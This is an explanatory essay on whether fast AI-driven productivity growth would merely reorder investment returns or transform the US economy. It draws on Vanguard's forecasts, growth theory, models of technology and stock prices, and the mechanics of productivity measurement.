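# Would rapid AI productivity growth only reshuffle investments, or transform the economy?

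## What is the difference between a reshuffle of investments and a transformation of the economy?

Productivity growth is a rise in how much an economy produces per hour of work. Over the long run, it determines how fast living standards can rise. Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed it up by taking over or assisting work that until now only people could do. People who agree on this still disagree about what would follow. Investors mostly ask which shares and bonds will do well, while economists who study growth ask whether jobs, incomes and the pace of growth will change.

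The two kinds of answer can seem to describe different technologies. Vanguard (2025), one of the world's largest fund managers, gives a 60% chance that AI lifts US economic growth to a trend of about 3% a year, well above what most professional forecasters and central banks expect. It therefore ranks high-quality US bonds first, followed by cheaply priced US shares and shares from other developed countries, with US technology shares behind them. Almost a year later, Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) forecasts 3% US growth for 2027 and still favours much the same groups. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that if machines could do essentially all work, growth would rise dramatically and workers' share of income would fall towards zero. They put no probabilities on particular scenarios, but they think such a regime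 will probably arrive at some point.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Investment returns depend on the price a buyer pays as well as on how the economy performs, so a forecaster can expect strong growth but poor returns on shares in the companies that supply the technology, if those shares are already overpriced.

### Terms for markets and terms for economies

An asset class is a group of investments that behave alike, such as US government bonds or US shares. Investors also sort shares by sector (banks, software, utilities) and by style, mainly value or growth. Imagine a water utility and a chip designer that each earn $5 a share. The utility trades at $60 and the chip designer at $200, because buyers expect the chip designer's profits to multiply. The utility is a value stock because its price is low relative to its current profits or assets. It probably also pays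 a decent dividend, which Vanguard's *Equity outlook* describes as a trait of value stocks. The chip designer is a growth stock. If its profits only double when buyers expected them to quadruple, its price can fall even though its business is excellent.

Rotation is a change in which asset classes, styles or sectors earn the highest returns. After 2000, many popular stocks on the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost favour while, as Vanguard points out, the spread of the internet and personal computers kept productivity high. Some group will earn the highest returns whether the economy is booming or slumping, so a change of leader is little evidence of how the whole economy is doing.

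Labour productivity, by contrast, is the output from an hour of work, adjusted for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest US figure, which compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year before. Productivity growth differs from growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, because GDP also rises when people work more hours. If hours grow by 0.5% and output per hour by 2%, GDP grows by about 2.5%. Vanguard's 3% is a GDP figure, so it implies that output per hour grows by less than 3% whenever total hours are rising.

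Structural change means a lasting shift in the shares of sectors, jobs and types of income. By Vanguard's count, farming took 12% of all US investment in 1949, more than any other industry. Today information and data processing leads with 7%, and farming has dropped out of the top five.

Unlike a reshuffle, a transformation requires both structural change across the whole economy and a lasting rise in the growth rate of output per person. Such a rise is hard to achieve. Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, a roughly nineteenfold increase, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Most of the jobs of 1876 disappeared or changed beyond recognition over that period, but the long-run growth rate hardly moved. The United States therefore had enormous structural change without the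 acceleration that a transformation also requires.

Whether AI can reach beyond a few industries depends largely on whether it is a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set three criteria, which Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate and apply:

- Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors.
- Improvement: it keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
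- Innovation spawning: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Electricity is Jovanovic and Rousseau's clearest example of pervasiveness. In about 1894 it supplied 1% of the horsepower in the median US manufacturing industry, and by 1929, when adoption levelled off, every manufacturing industry they tracked had adopted it on a large scale. Computers spread less evenly but did better on the other two criteria, with far steeper price declines and a stronger surge in patents. Jovanovic and Rousseau also concede that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so people can disagree about whether a new one deserves the label.

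In June, *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper on systems that produce text, images and code, reported "clear signs" that the technology meets the criteria, but warned that the productivity gains would take a long time. By September, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by the same four economists, referred to "suggestive evidence". The more cautious wording seems safer, since two of the criteria concern what a technology does over decades and generative AI has been in wide use for about four years.

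### Four combinations

A large or small reshuffle of investments could accompany either a large or a small change in the economy. Each of these four combinations is plausible.

| | Small economic change | Large economic change |
|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | AI keeps growth near its old 2%, and share prices already allow for that | Output per hour climbs for decades, wages absorb the gains, and capital earns its usual return |
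| Large rotation | AI disappoints, expensive technology shares fall, and bonds come out ahead | Growth settles at a higher trend while profits pass from the builders of AI to its users |

Vanguard gives odds of about 30% to a scenario in which AI disappoints. Company profits grow by only 3% to 5% a year, investors stop paying high multiples of those profits, and US shares return between −2% and 2% a year for a decade, against roughly 4% for high-quality bonds. Wealth moves between investors, but hardly anyone's job has to change. This is the purest reshuffle in the grid, and it happens because AI fails to raise productivity.

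Vanguard's main scenario combines a rotation in investments with a change in the economy. AI spreads through all sectors and growth reaches its 3% trend. Competition reduces the profits of the companies now building data centres, while businesses that use AI to cut costs do better than investors expected. Both the rotation and the economic change result from the technology spreading from its makers to everybody else.

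A large economic change with little rotation between investments follows from a standard argument in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. AI at first raises the return on machines, so companies build more of them until the return falls back to its normal level. Each worker then has more and better equipment, and the lasting gains end up in wages. The argument is limited because it concerns the average return on capital, and one group of companies could still pull far ahead of another while the average stayed the same. It also assumes that machines keep needing workers. If machines can replace people almost everywhere, extra capital no longer runs short of labour to work with, and its return can stay high.

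In the remaining case, neither markets nor the economy change much. Jones calls the economic half of this case "business as usual", in which AI is the latest in a line of inventions that each kept 2% growth going a while longer. The market half looks less likely at current prices. In November 2025, US shares cost about 37 times their long-run average earnings, within the most expensive tenth of readings since 1988. Buyers at such prices expect something better than business as usual, and an uneventful economy would probably disappoint them enough to cause a rotation.

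### Three sizes of economic change

"Large" in the grid covers everything from a good decade to a break with all recorded history, so it helps to separate the sizes.

The smallest change is a temporary rise in productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example. Productivity grows faster while people are installing bulbs. Once every room has one, growth returns to its old rate, but output per hour stays permanently higher. If growth ran at 3% a year instead of 1.5% for ten years and then reverted, output per hour would end up about 16% above its old path, a large gain. The gain is smaller in the "modest" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI leaves US GDP in 2030 only 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been.

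An ordinary technology boom adds about a percentage point to annual growth for a decade or more, while sectors and occupations change over several decades. Baily and colleagues give the example of the electric dynamo, which kept growth up by prompting further inventions. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, describes a boom of roughly this size. Vanguard's main forecast is at the low end of the range. The firm describes AI as potentially transformative, but its forecast of 3% growth is 0.6 percentage points above the 2.4% average of the past five years. A boom of this kind counts as a transformation only if the faster growth lasts and the structural changes reach the whole economy.

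A new growth regime would differ in kind from a reshuffle of investments. Trammell and Korinek define it as a break from two patterns that have held in industrial economies for generations: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Economists call these patterns the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five workers in office, sales, professional and managerial occupations is unemployed.

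People who all expect a great deal from AI disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of energy and land. They concluded that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration, but that nobody should be highly confident of one. *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues the position stated in its title. Jones holds that acceleration is distinctly possible but will arrive slowly, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post about Jones's argument on the blog Conversable Economist, concludes that the effects on growth will be modest over that period. A person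 can therefore expect AI to transform the economy eventually and still expect the next ten years of data to look ordinary.

Doubling times show how much rides on the difference. At a growth rate $g$, output per hour doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

| Annual growth in output per hour | Years to double | Multiple after a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 23 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 7 | 45 |

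In any single year, productivity growth of 1.5% is hard to distinguish from 3%, since the difference is only $1.50 on an hour's output worth $100. Over a working life, output per hour would not quite double at 1.5% a year, but would more than triple at 3%. At 10%, it would nearly double between a child's birth and their first year of school.

### What "only a reshuffle" would require

Fast productivity growth across an economy means, by definition, that an average hour of work produces more, whatever happens to shares and bonds. The gains have to reach somebody as higher pay, higher profits, lower prices or more free time. Anyone who expects AI to raise productivity quickly but only reshuffle investments therefore has to explain how both can be true, and there are only a few possible explanations.

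AI's productivity gains might stay within a few sectors. If an industry that produces 5% of national output becomes 10% more productive and the others don't change, output per hour across the economy rises by only about 0.5%. Shareholders in that industry could earn very high returns while national income barely rises.

The gains might instead be brief, as with the light bulb. A few years of faster growth can make share prices rise and fall, but the economy then grows at its former rate from a somewhat higher level of output.

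The remaining possibility is that productivity rises broadly and for a long time, but jobs and income shares stay much the same because productivity grows at similar rates across sectors and wages keep up with profits. "Only a reshuffle" would then describe only the economy's structure, not its size. This is the weakest form of the claim because people would be a good deal richer, but it would still matter to anyone who fears mass unemployment or a collapse in the labour share.

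Labour market evidence cannot yet show whether AI will only reshuffle investments or transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's measured effects on employment have so far been muted, which is equally consistent with effects that stay small and with the early years of a much larger change. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

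## How can a new technology reorder investment returns?

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever a company pays out in future, whether as dividends or by buying back its own shares. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. Buyers therefore mark down, or discount, each future payout by the yearly return they require, and the share price is the sum of the discounted payouts. If the next payout is $D$, payouts grow at a constant rate $g$, and buyers require a return of $r$ a year, then

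$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \cdots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

as long as $r$ is larger than $g$.

If the required return r is 8% and expected growth g is 3%, the price is 20 times the payout. If a new technology raises expected growth to 4%, the price rises to 25 times the payout, a 25% gain. But if the required return also rises, to 9%, the price stays at 20 times the payout despite the faster expected growth.

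The 25% gain goes to people who already held the share when the news came. Someone who buys afterwards, at 25 times the annual payout, can expect 4% a year from the payout and 4% from growth, or 8% in total. A buyer at 20 times the payout, before the news, also expected 8%, with 5% from the payout and 3% from growth. The company is now worth more, but its shares offer new buyers the same expected return as before. If growth turns out to be 3% after all, the price falls back to 20 times the payout, a 20% loss, even though the payout kept growing. Unusually high or low returns come from outcomes that differ from what the price already allowed for.

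News about growth moves a share's price more when investors already expect fast growth. With r at 8%, a share priced for 6% growth costs 50 times its payout, and one priced for 2% growth costs about 17 times. If both growth rates fall by one percentage point, the expensive share loses a third of its price and the cheap one loses a seventh. The formula is crude, since no company can grow at 6% forever in an economy growing at 3%, but it shows why growth stocks react so strongly to news about the distant future.

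### Old firms, new firms and their customers

A technology can raise total profits and still hurt most existing shareholders if the profits go to companies they don't own. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, argues that this happened in the 1970s. By late 1972 Intel had developed its second computer chip, and affordable personal computers followed within two years. Large established companies were good at improving their products gradually, but investors feared that these companies' equipment and habits would soon be obsolete, and lowered the price they would pay for the shares. The companies that would profit from cheap computing were still private or did not yet exist. Microsoft, for example, went public in 1986.

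The total value of US shares dropped from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed there for about ten years, then climbed to 132% by 1996. Companies that were already on the main exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. An investor who bought the whole market in 1968 and never added companies that listed later would have suffered the fall and missed most of the recovery.

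The oil shock is the obvious alternative explanation for the crash of 1973–74. Jovanovic replies that oil-intensive sectors fell no further than others, while the sectors that relied most on information technology fell furthest. That pattern is evidence for the theory, but the theory still assumes a lot of foresight. Investors in 1973 would have had to predict, from an early chip, a boom that took another two decades to show up in productivity figures.

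Investors can also do well by buying the newcomers. The companies that joined the US stock market in the 1920s, many of them selling products for newly electrified homes and factories, were together worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998. That was far more than the entrants of any other decade before the 1960s, despite the crash of 1929 and the Depression. Jovanovic finds that the overvaluation of the 1920s was concentrated among the older firms, so new companies are not always the overpriced ones.

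Competition can take the profits away from old and new firms alike. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $90 to make, and AI cuts the cost to $80. Its profit doubles from $10 to $20. Once its rivals have the same tools, they can undercut it, pushing the price down towards $90. At that price, the company's profit is back to $10 and the customer saves $10. The extra profit disappears once rivals catch up, even though the productivity gain is permanent. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) treats this as the normal outcome, with new technology benefiting workers and consumers rather than producers in the long run.

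The share price depends heavily on how long the head start lasts. Suppose a share will pay out $10 next year, the discount rate (r) is 8% and payouts grow at 3% a year (g). The share costs $200. An extra $10 a year for three years is worth about $26 today, which raises the price by 13%. If payouts doubled permanently, the price would double too. Investors who mistake a three-year advantage for a lasting one will overpay badly, even if they are right about what the technology can do.

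### Workers, shareholders and inventors

Profits are a fairly small share of national income, so a small change in what workers receive makes a large change, in percentage terms, in what shareholders receive. Suppose that out of every $100 of income, workers get $60, shareholders get $10, and the rest goes to taxes, interest and replacing worn-out equipment. If one dollar moves from workers to shareholders, profits rise by 10% without any economic growth.

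From 1989 to 2017, the value of US corporate shares per person, after inflation, rose by 7.2% a year, or about sevenfold in total. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) estimates that 40% of the rise came from income moving towards shareholders, mainly at workers' expense, and only 25% from economic growth. It attributes another 21% to investors demanding less compensation for risk and 14% to lower interest rates.

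These percentages depend on the model behind them. The discussion-paper version of *How the Wealth Was Won*, by Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald, attributed 54% of the rise to redistribution and 24% to growth. The later version reduced the part credited to redistribution by a quarter but hardly changed the part credited to growth. The finding that growth explains only a minority of the rise therefore seems more reliable than the exact size of the transfer from workers.

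US shareholders thus did very well for three decades while economic growth slowed. Shares could also do badly in a boom, if AI speeds up growth but employers have to compete so hard for workers that wages absorb the gains. A lasting shift in income between workers and shareholders, in either direction, changes both the structure of the economy and the price of a whole asset class, so in this case reshuffling investments and transforming the economy are partly the same event.

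Inventors, like workers, have a claim on the value a new technology creates. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) models "inventors" as a group that includes founders, early employees, venture capitalists and some executives, who sell their ideas to companies and bargain for a share of what each new project is worth. Nobody can sell a claim on ideas they haven't had yet, so an ordinary investor cannot buy a stake in the next decade's inventors, even by owning every company on the stock market.

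In the model, the outcome depends on the form the technology takes. Some progress makes existing workers and equipment more productive, which raises wages and profits immediately. Other progress comes built into new equipment, which competes with what companies already own. A wave of this second kind lowers the value of old projects, and part of the value of the new ones goes to the inventors. Companies also cut their payouts for a while to pay for the new investment. Shareholders as a group can therefore lose, even though output, wages and payouts all rise later. AI seems to involve both kinds, since a better AI model can help existing office staff work faster but also requires new chips and data centres.

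Within the stock market, a wave of new technology favours companies with few existing projects and many prospects, whose shares are typically growth stocks. Kogan and colleagues assume that people mind falling behind others as well as being poor. Growth stocks then serve as insurance against others getting rich from the new technology, because they earn more than value stocks when invention surges. People accept a lower average return on insurance, so growth stocks earn less than value stocks in ordinary times.

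To test this, they estimated the value of new patents from how much each company's share price moved when news of the patent came out. When the total value of new patents rose, investment increased, returns on the market as a whole fell, and returns on growth stocks rose relative to those on value stocks. Inequality of income, wealth and consumption also rose. After rapid progress in an industry, its cheaply valued firms became less profitable relative to its highly valued ones. These results fit the theory, but they are correlations, and they leave out private companies and unpatented inventions, which is a serious gap for a theory about gains that bypass the stock market.

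### Discount rates, and booms that end in a fall

The required return $r$ is the interest rate on a safe asset plus a risk premium. Faster expected growth tends to raise interest rates, which offsets some of its benefit to share prices. The risk premium can also change, and Pastor and Veronesi use such changes to explain why share prices often soar and then collapse during technological revolutions.

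The model economy has a large sector using an old technology and a tiny one trying out a new technology. Nobody knows at the start how productive the new technology will be, and it is as likely to be worse than the old one as better. People learn about it by watching the small sector. If their estimate of the gain passes a certain threshold, the whole economy adopts the new technology and cannot switch back.

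At first, uncertainty about growth raises the new companies' share prices. Suppose a company's payouts could grow at either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth about 14 times its payout in the bad case and 33 times in the good one. The average is nearly 24 times, more than the 20 times it would be worth if 3% growth were certain, because fast growth adds more to the price than slow growth takes away. Investors also demand no extra return for this risk, because the sector is so small that its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth, and they can spread their money across many such investments.

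Good news then raises expected profits and share prices. But it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's income would then depend on how well it works, and investors could not diversify the risk away. They start to demand a higher return on all shares, especially those of the new companies. Eventually, just as the technology is about to succeed, this higher discount rate outweighs the better profits and prices fall.

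Nobody in this model economy makes a mistake. Pastor and Veronesi simulated it 50,000 times, and it adopted the technology in only about 2% of the runs. Across all the runs, investors earned on average exactly the return they had required. The boom and fall appear when one looks only at the runs that ended in adoption, as historians do when they study railways and the internet and ignore inventions that failed. Investors could not have known during the boom whether the economy would adopt the technology. The pattern is strongest when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast.

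The main evidence for the model comes from beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. If the risk of a new technology is spreading to the whole economy, the beta of the new companies should rise. Pastor and Veronesi used the Nasdaq index to represent the new economy and the older New York exchanges to represent the old one. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Volatility rose in both groups of shares. The three-year average of annual growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) rose from about 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005.

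They found a similar pattern in early American railways. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%, at about the time when the tracks crossed the Mississippi and it became clear that railways would dominate transport. This test is much weaker than the internet one. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and the estimates of beta have wide margins of error. Embezzlement at a large financial company, the loss of a gold shipment at sea and a banking panic may also have affected share prices in 1857. In both tests, the date of adoption is partly inferred from the share prices that the model is supposed to explain.

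The more familiar explanation is that investors act irrationally. The economists Robert Shiller and Carlota Perez argue that a real invention sets off a boom in which rising prices attract buyers who expect further rises, until no new buyers are left. A chart of share prices cannot show whether this explanation or the rational one is right, because both predict a rise and a fall. The two explanations differ on whether a patient investor could have profited, on average, by selling during the boom.

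Each explanation accounts for some evidence that the other cannot easily explain. Mass enthusiasm gives no particular reason for beta to double, so Pastor and Veronesi argue that behavioural biases are unlikely to be the full explanation. Their own model includes only negligible investment in the new technology before adoption, so it cannot explain why telecoms companies in the 1990s laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused years later. They accept that irrationality may have played a part. They also report that a separate study of industry booms from 1972 to 2004 strongly supported the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. This matters for AI because eight large companies account for about two-thirds of the planned investment. Both mechanisms probably operate, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

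### Vanguard's case for a boom with poor technology returns

Vanguard's December 2025 outlook applies several of these channels to AI. It is the clearest statement from a large investor that technology shares can disappoint during an economic boom. Its forecast for US shares as a whole is based on three scenarios.

| Scenario | Odds | Company profits, growth a year | Price paid per dollar of profit | US share returns a year, over 10 years |
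|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better than expected | 10% | 8% or more | Stays high or rises | 8% to 10% |
| AI spreads widely and the economy grows at 3% | 60% | 6% to 8% | Falls slightly | 5% to 7% |
| AI disappoints | 30% | 3% to 5% | Falls markedly | −2% to 2% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 6% to 7% | | 4% to 5% |

Vanguard projects annual returns of about 7% for US value stocks, 6% for shares in other developed countries and 4% for high-quality bonds. It ranks the bonds first because they offer the best return relative to risk. It does not publish a figure for technology shares, but if value stocks make up roughly half of a market that returns 4.5%, the other half would have to return about 2%.

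The forecast is low for two reasons. First, the AI companies are spending so much, in what resembles an arms race, that they may never recoup the investment. Vanguard estimates that $3.1 trillion of spending from 2025 to 2027 has a net present value of −$0.9 trillion, meaning that the discounted profits fall $0.9 trillion short of the outlay. Second, new competitors may take the profits, as today's giants once did by building on the internet infrastructure of the late 1990s. In its summary, Vanguard frames the first reason differently, citing the very high profits that investors already expect. The two versions are compatible, since heavy spending hurts shareholders most when the share price assumes that it will pay off.

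Vanguard sells every kind of fund it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in customers diversifying. It has no obvious interest in talking down technology shares, which make up much of any fund that tracks the US market. Its reasoning is still worth testing.

The central claim still holds. In the 60% scenario, profits grow by about 7% a year and shares return about 6%. Ignoring dividends, the price investors pay for a dollar of profit would have to fall by only about 9% over the decade, which is not extreme when valuations start near the top of their historical range.

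The ranking is more fragile because it depends heavily on the odds. If AI had a 30% chance of beating expectations and a 10% chance of disappointing, rather than the reverse, the average return on US shares would be about 6.3% instead of 4.5%, using the midpoint of each range. The estimate of −$0.9 trillion is equally sensitive to its assumptions. It uses a discount rate of 15% a year, but becomes a gain of $4.1 trillion with a rate of 10% and strong protection from competitors.

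Vanguard expects businesses that use AI to gain as competition erodes AI suppliers' profits, but those businesses face competition too. If banks all cut their costs with the same software, much of the saving should reach customers through lower fees and better interest rates. The case for value stocks would then rest more on their lower price than on any special benefit from AI.

Vanguard considers value stocks more attractive than growth stocks, "especially if AI transforms the economy", but Kogan and colleagues found in *Left Behind* that growth stocks did better when the value of new inventions surged. Both can be right if stock prices already reflect the surge from AI. Growth stocks would then have made their gains before 2026 and would now offer the low average return of expensive insurance. If AI progress still exceeds what prices reflect, the patent evidence favours growth stocks.

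The forecast covers five to ten years, so it is a weak guide to any single year. For 2026, Vanguard expected solid returns on US shares, possibly above 10%. A good year for technology shares would not refute the forecast, and it could lower later returns by raising the starting price.

### AI as a shift between kinds of capital

A smaller reshuffle takes place in what companies build. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy of workers and retirees in which firms combine labour, ordinary physical capital and AI capital, and wages, interest rates and asset prices adjust together. Yango then makes AI capital slightly more productive and traces the effects.

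The return on AI capital immediately rises by 0.43%, so savers move their money towards it. Because total saving cannot change much in the short run, the additional AI capital crowds out buildings and ordinary machines. Output rises by only 0.11%, the real interest rate by 0.08% and wages by 0.027%. Yango calls this a reallocation "across asset classes", meaning these two types of capital rather than shares and bonds. In his model, an increase in longevity of the same statistical size instead lowers the real interest rate by about 0.2%, because people save more for retirement.

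The model's assumptions guarantee much of this result, which limits how far these numbers support the view that AI mostly moves investments around. The improvement in AI fades by 15% each period, with about half of it gone after four periods, so it cannot produce a lasting rise in growth. The economy is closed, so foreign savings cannot pay for data centres while leaving other domestic investment intact. Profits cannot move from old companies to new ones because all firms are alike. The funds that invest people's savings are indifferent to risk, which excludes the mechanism that Pastor and Veronesi describe.

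The results for workers depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative prices change. Yango sets it at 2. Above about 3, more AI capital would lower wages. Between 1 and about 3, more AI capital raises wages but reduces workers' share of income, because output grows faster than pay. At 2, with hours and physical capital held fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, while the labour share falls by about 1%, or roughly half a percentage point of national income. Most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital in general are below 1. If the elasticity for AI capital were also below 1, more AI capital would raise the labour share, but direct estimates for AI are scarce.

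## How is productivity measured, and what do the figures miss?

Statistical offices calculate productivity from separate surveys of sales, prices and working time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) takes the dollar value of what businesses produce, removes price increases to get real output, and divides an index of real output by an index of hours worked.

If sales rise by 6%, prices by 2.5% and hours worked by 1%, real output rises by about 3.4% and output per hour by 2.4%. But if one point of the price rise was really payment for better products, prices adjusted for quality rose by only 1.5%, and output per hour grew by 3.4%. An error in measured price growth therefore produces an equal and opposite error in measured productivity growth.

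The headline productivity figure in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) measures output per hour worked. Hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers. BLS subtracts paid leave, adds unpaid overtime, and estimates the hours of the self-employed from a household survey. Output is GDP minus the output of general government, nonprofit institutions and households, which leaves about 77% of the economy. The figure therefore misses productivity gains at institutions such as charity hospitals and state universities.

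### What is left after counting the inputs

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because the same people and equipment produce more. Growth accounting splits the total into these three parts:

$$g_{Y/H} = \alpha\, g_{K/H} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{q} + g_{A}$$

Here $g$ is a growth rate, $Y/H$ is output per hour, $K/H$ is capital per hour, $q$ is the average skill of an hour's work, $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Statisticians can estimate everything except $A$, so they calculate TFP by subtraction.

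If capital's share is 0.35 and capital per hour grows at 4%, capital deepening contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points. With 0.2 points from worker skills and 1.0 from TFP, output per hour grows by 2.6%.

An investment boom can raise this figure without any improvement in technology. If capital per hour had grown at 2%, it would have contributed 0.7 points, and productivity growth would have been 1.9%. Doubling that growth rate through more investment in data centres, offices or trucks adds the other 0.7 points.

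Such a boost eventually fades. In the example, capital per hour grows at 4% and output per hour at only 2.6%, so each dollar of capital yields a little less every year, and companies will eventually slow their investment. If capital per hour can grow only as fast as output per hour in the long run, growth settles at (0.2 + 1.0) / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.8% a year. By the same arithmetic, an extra point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.5 points to productivity growth, because better technology makes further investment worthwhile. A lasting acceleration therefore depends much more on TFP or workers' skills than on the size of the building programme.

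Any error in the other terms also ends up in TFP. The formula weights capital by its share of income, which assumes that competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output. If part of that 35% is really monopoly profit and the true weight is 25%, capital contributed 1.0 points, and TFP grew at 1.4% instead of 1.0%.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, and BLS jointly publish a breakdown of US output growth into contributions from capital, labour and TFP. Total output grew by an average of 2.33% a year from 1997 to 2024, with capital contributing 1.10 points, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65 (BEA, 2026). Growth was faster from 2021 to 2024, at 2.68% a year, because people worked more hours. Labour's contribution nearly doubled to 1.13 points, while TFP's slipped to 0.60.

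### From industries to the whole economy

An industry's effect on national TFP depends on its size, and the right measure of size is its sales relative to GDP. Economists call these ratios Domar weights, after Evsey Domar:

$$g_A = \sum_i \frac{\text{sales}_i}{\text{GDP}}\; g_{A_i}$$

The weights add up to more than one because industries sell to each other. Imagine an economy in which millers sell $50 of flour to bakers, who sell $100 of bread to the public. GDP is $100, because the price of the bread already includes the flour, but sales total $150. If millers get 1% more flour from the same inputs, the gain is worth $0.50. If bakers get 1% more bread from theirs, the gain is worth $1. Together the gains add $1.50, or 1.5%, to GDP, although each industry improved by only 1%.

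Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this rule holds for any network of suppliers if markets are efficient and the changes are small. To a first approximation, only a company's sales matter, not its position in the supply chain. The rule can fail for large changes because they alter the weights.

Computer and electronics makers accounted for about 1.5% of the value that US industries added between 1997 and 2024, yet BEA credits them with more than a quarter of annual TFP growth (0.17 of 0.65 percentage points). If their sales came to 3% of GDP, their own TFP must have grown by 5% to 6% a year. The next-largest contributors were retailing, property and computer systems design. Together with electronics, they accounted for two-thirds of total TFP growth, and the other 59 industries produced the rest.

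Some of these entries are doubtful. Construction subtracts 0.06 points a year, but economists disagree about whether builders became less efficient, regulation held them back or the statistics are wrong. Property's gain may come from pricing the output of housing with rents but the buildings with a different method.

Output per hour can also change when workers move between industries. Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work, 20 in software at $150 an hour and 80 in care at $50. Average output is $70 an hour. AI then makes software workers 25% more productive, raising their output to $187.50 an hour. If nobody moves, the average rises to $77.50, a gain of 10.7%. But if customers want no more software than before, the industry needs only 16 hours, and the other four move to care. Average output is then $72, a gain of 2.9%. The gain within software added $7.50, and the movement of workers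 to a less productive sector subtracted $5.50. National figures show only the net change, so a modest number can conceal a large gain in one industry and a large movement of workers out of it.

### Why one quarter proves little

US agencies report quarterly changes at annual rates, which show how much growth there would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2025, which BLS first reported as an annual rate of 4.9%. Annualising also multiplies errors, so if statisticians misjudge the level of output by a quarter of a percent, the reported growth rate moves by a full percentage point.

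Errors of that size are routine. BLS later raised the 4.9% to 5.2% without changing output, because new payroll data showed fewer hours. For the following quarter, it first published 2.8%, then revised the figure to 1.8% after estimated output growth fell from 2.6% to 1.5% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). The estimate of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, according to Quartz (2026), and by July had risen to 2.1%. Anyone who acted on the second estimate would have been misled, since the third was close to the first.

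Even perfectly measured productivity would swing with the business cycle. Companies keep experienced staff through a short slump, so output falls faster than hours and productivity drops. When orders return, the same staff get busier and productivity jumps. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows GDP growth rising from 2.2% in the second quarter to 4.3% in the third, too quick a change to come from a new technology spreading through the economy. Because of these swings, BLS also reports average productivity growth over whole business cycles.

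Changes in who has a job can affect measured productivity just as much. If restaurants lay off staff who produce $30 an hour and offices keep staff who produce $80, average output per hour rises although nobody works any better, and it falls when the restaurants rehire. In 2022 US businesses increased hours by 4.0% and output by 2.5%, so measured productivity fell by 1.5%. Rehiring after the pandemic probably explains part of that fall.

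### How AI spending enters GDP

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) points out that no product category in BEA's detailed tables consists only of AI. The tables group chips, software and research for AI with other chips, software and research, even though they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws.

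The effect of an AI purchase on GDP depends on whether it counts as an investment or an intermediate input. In one example, a telephone company pays $100 for a custom-built customer service program that contains AI. The program will last for years, so it counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP. If the company spends the same amount developing the program itself, half on research and half on software, GDP also rises by $100. In a third example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells the program it writes for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125, because the tool is an intermediate input, like the flour in bread. The AI company accounts for $25 of that and the software firm for $75. If the tool made the programmers faster, that benefit is part of the software firm's profit, and nobody can separate it from the rest.

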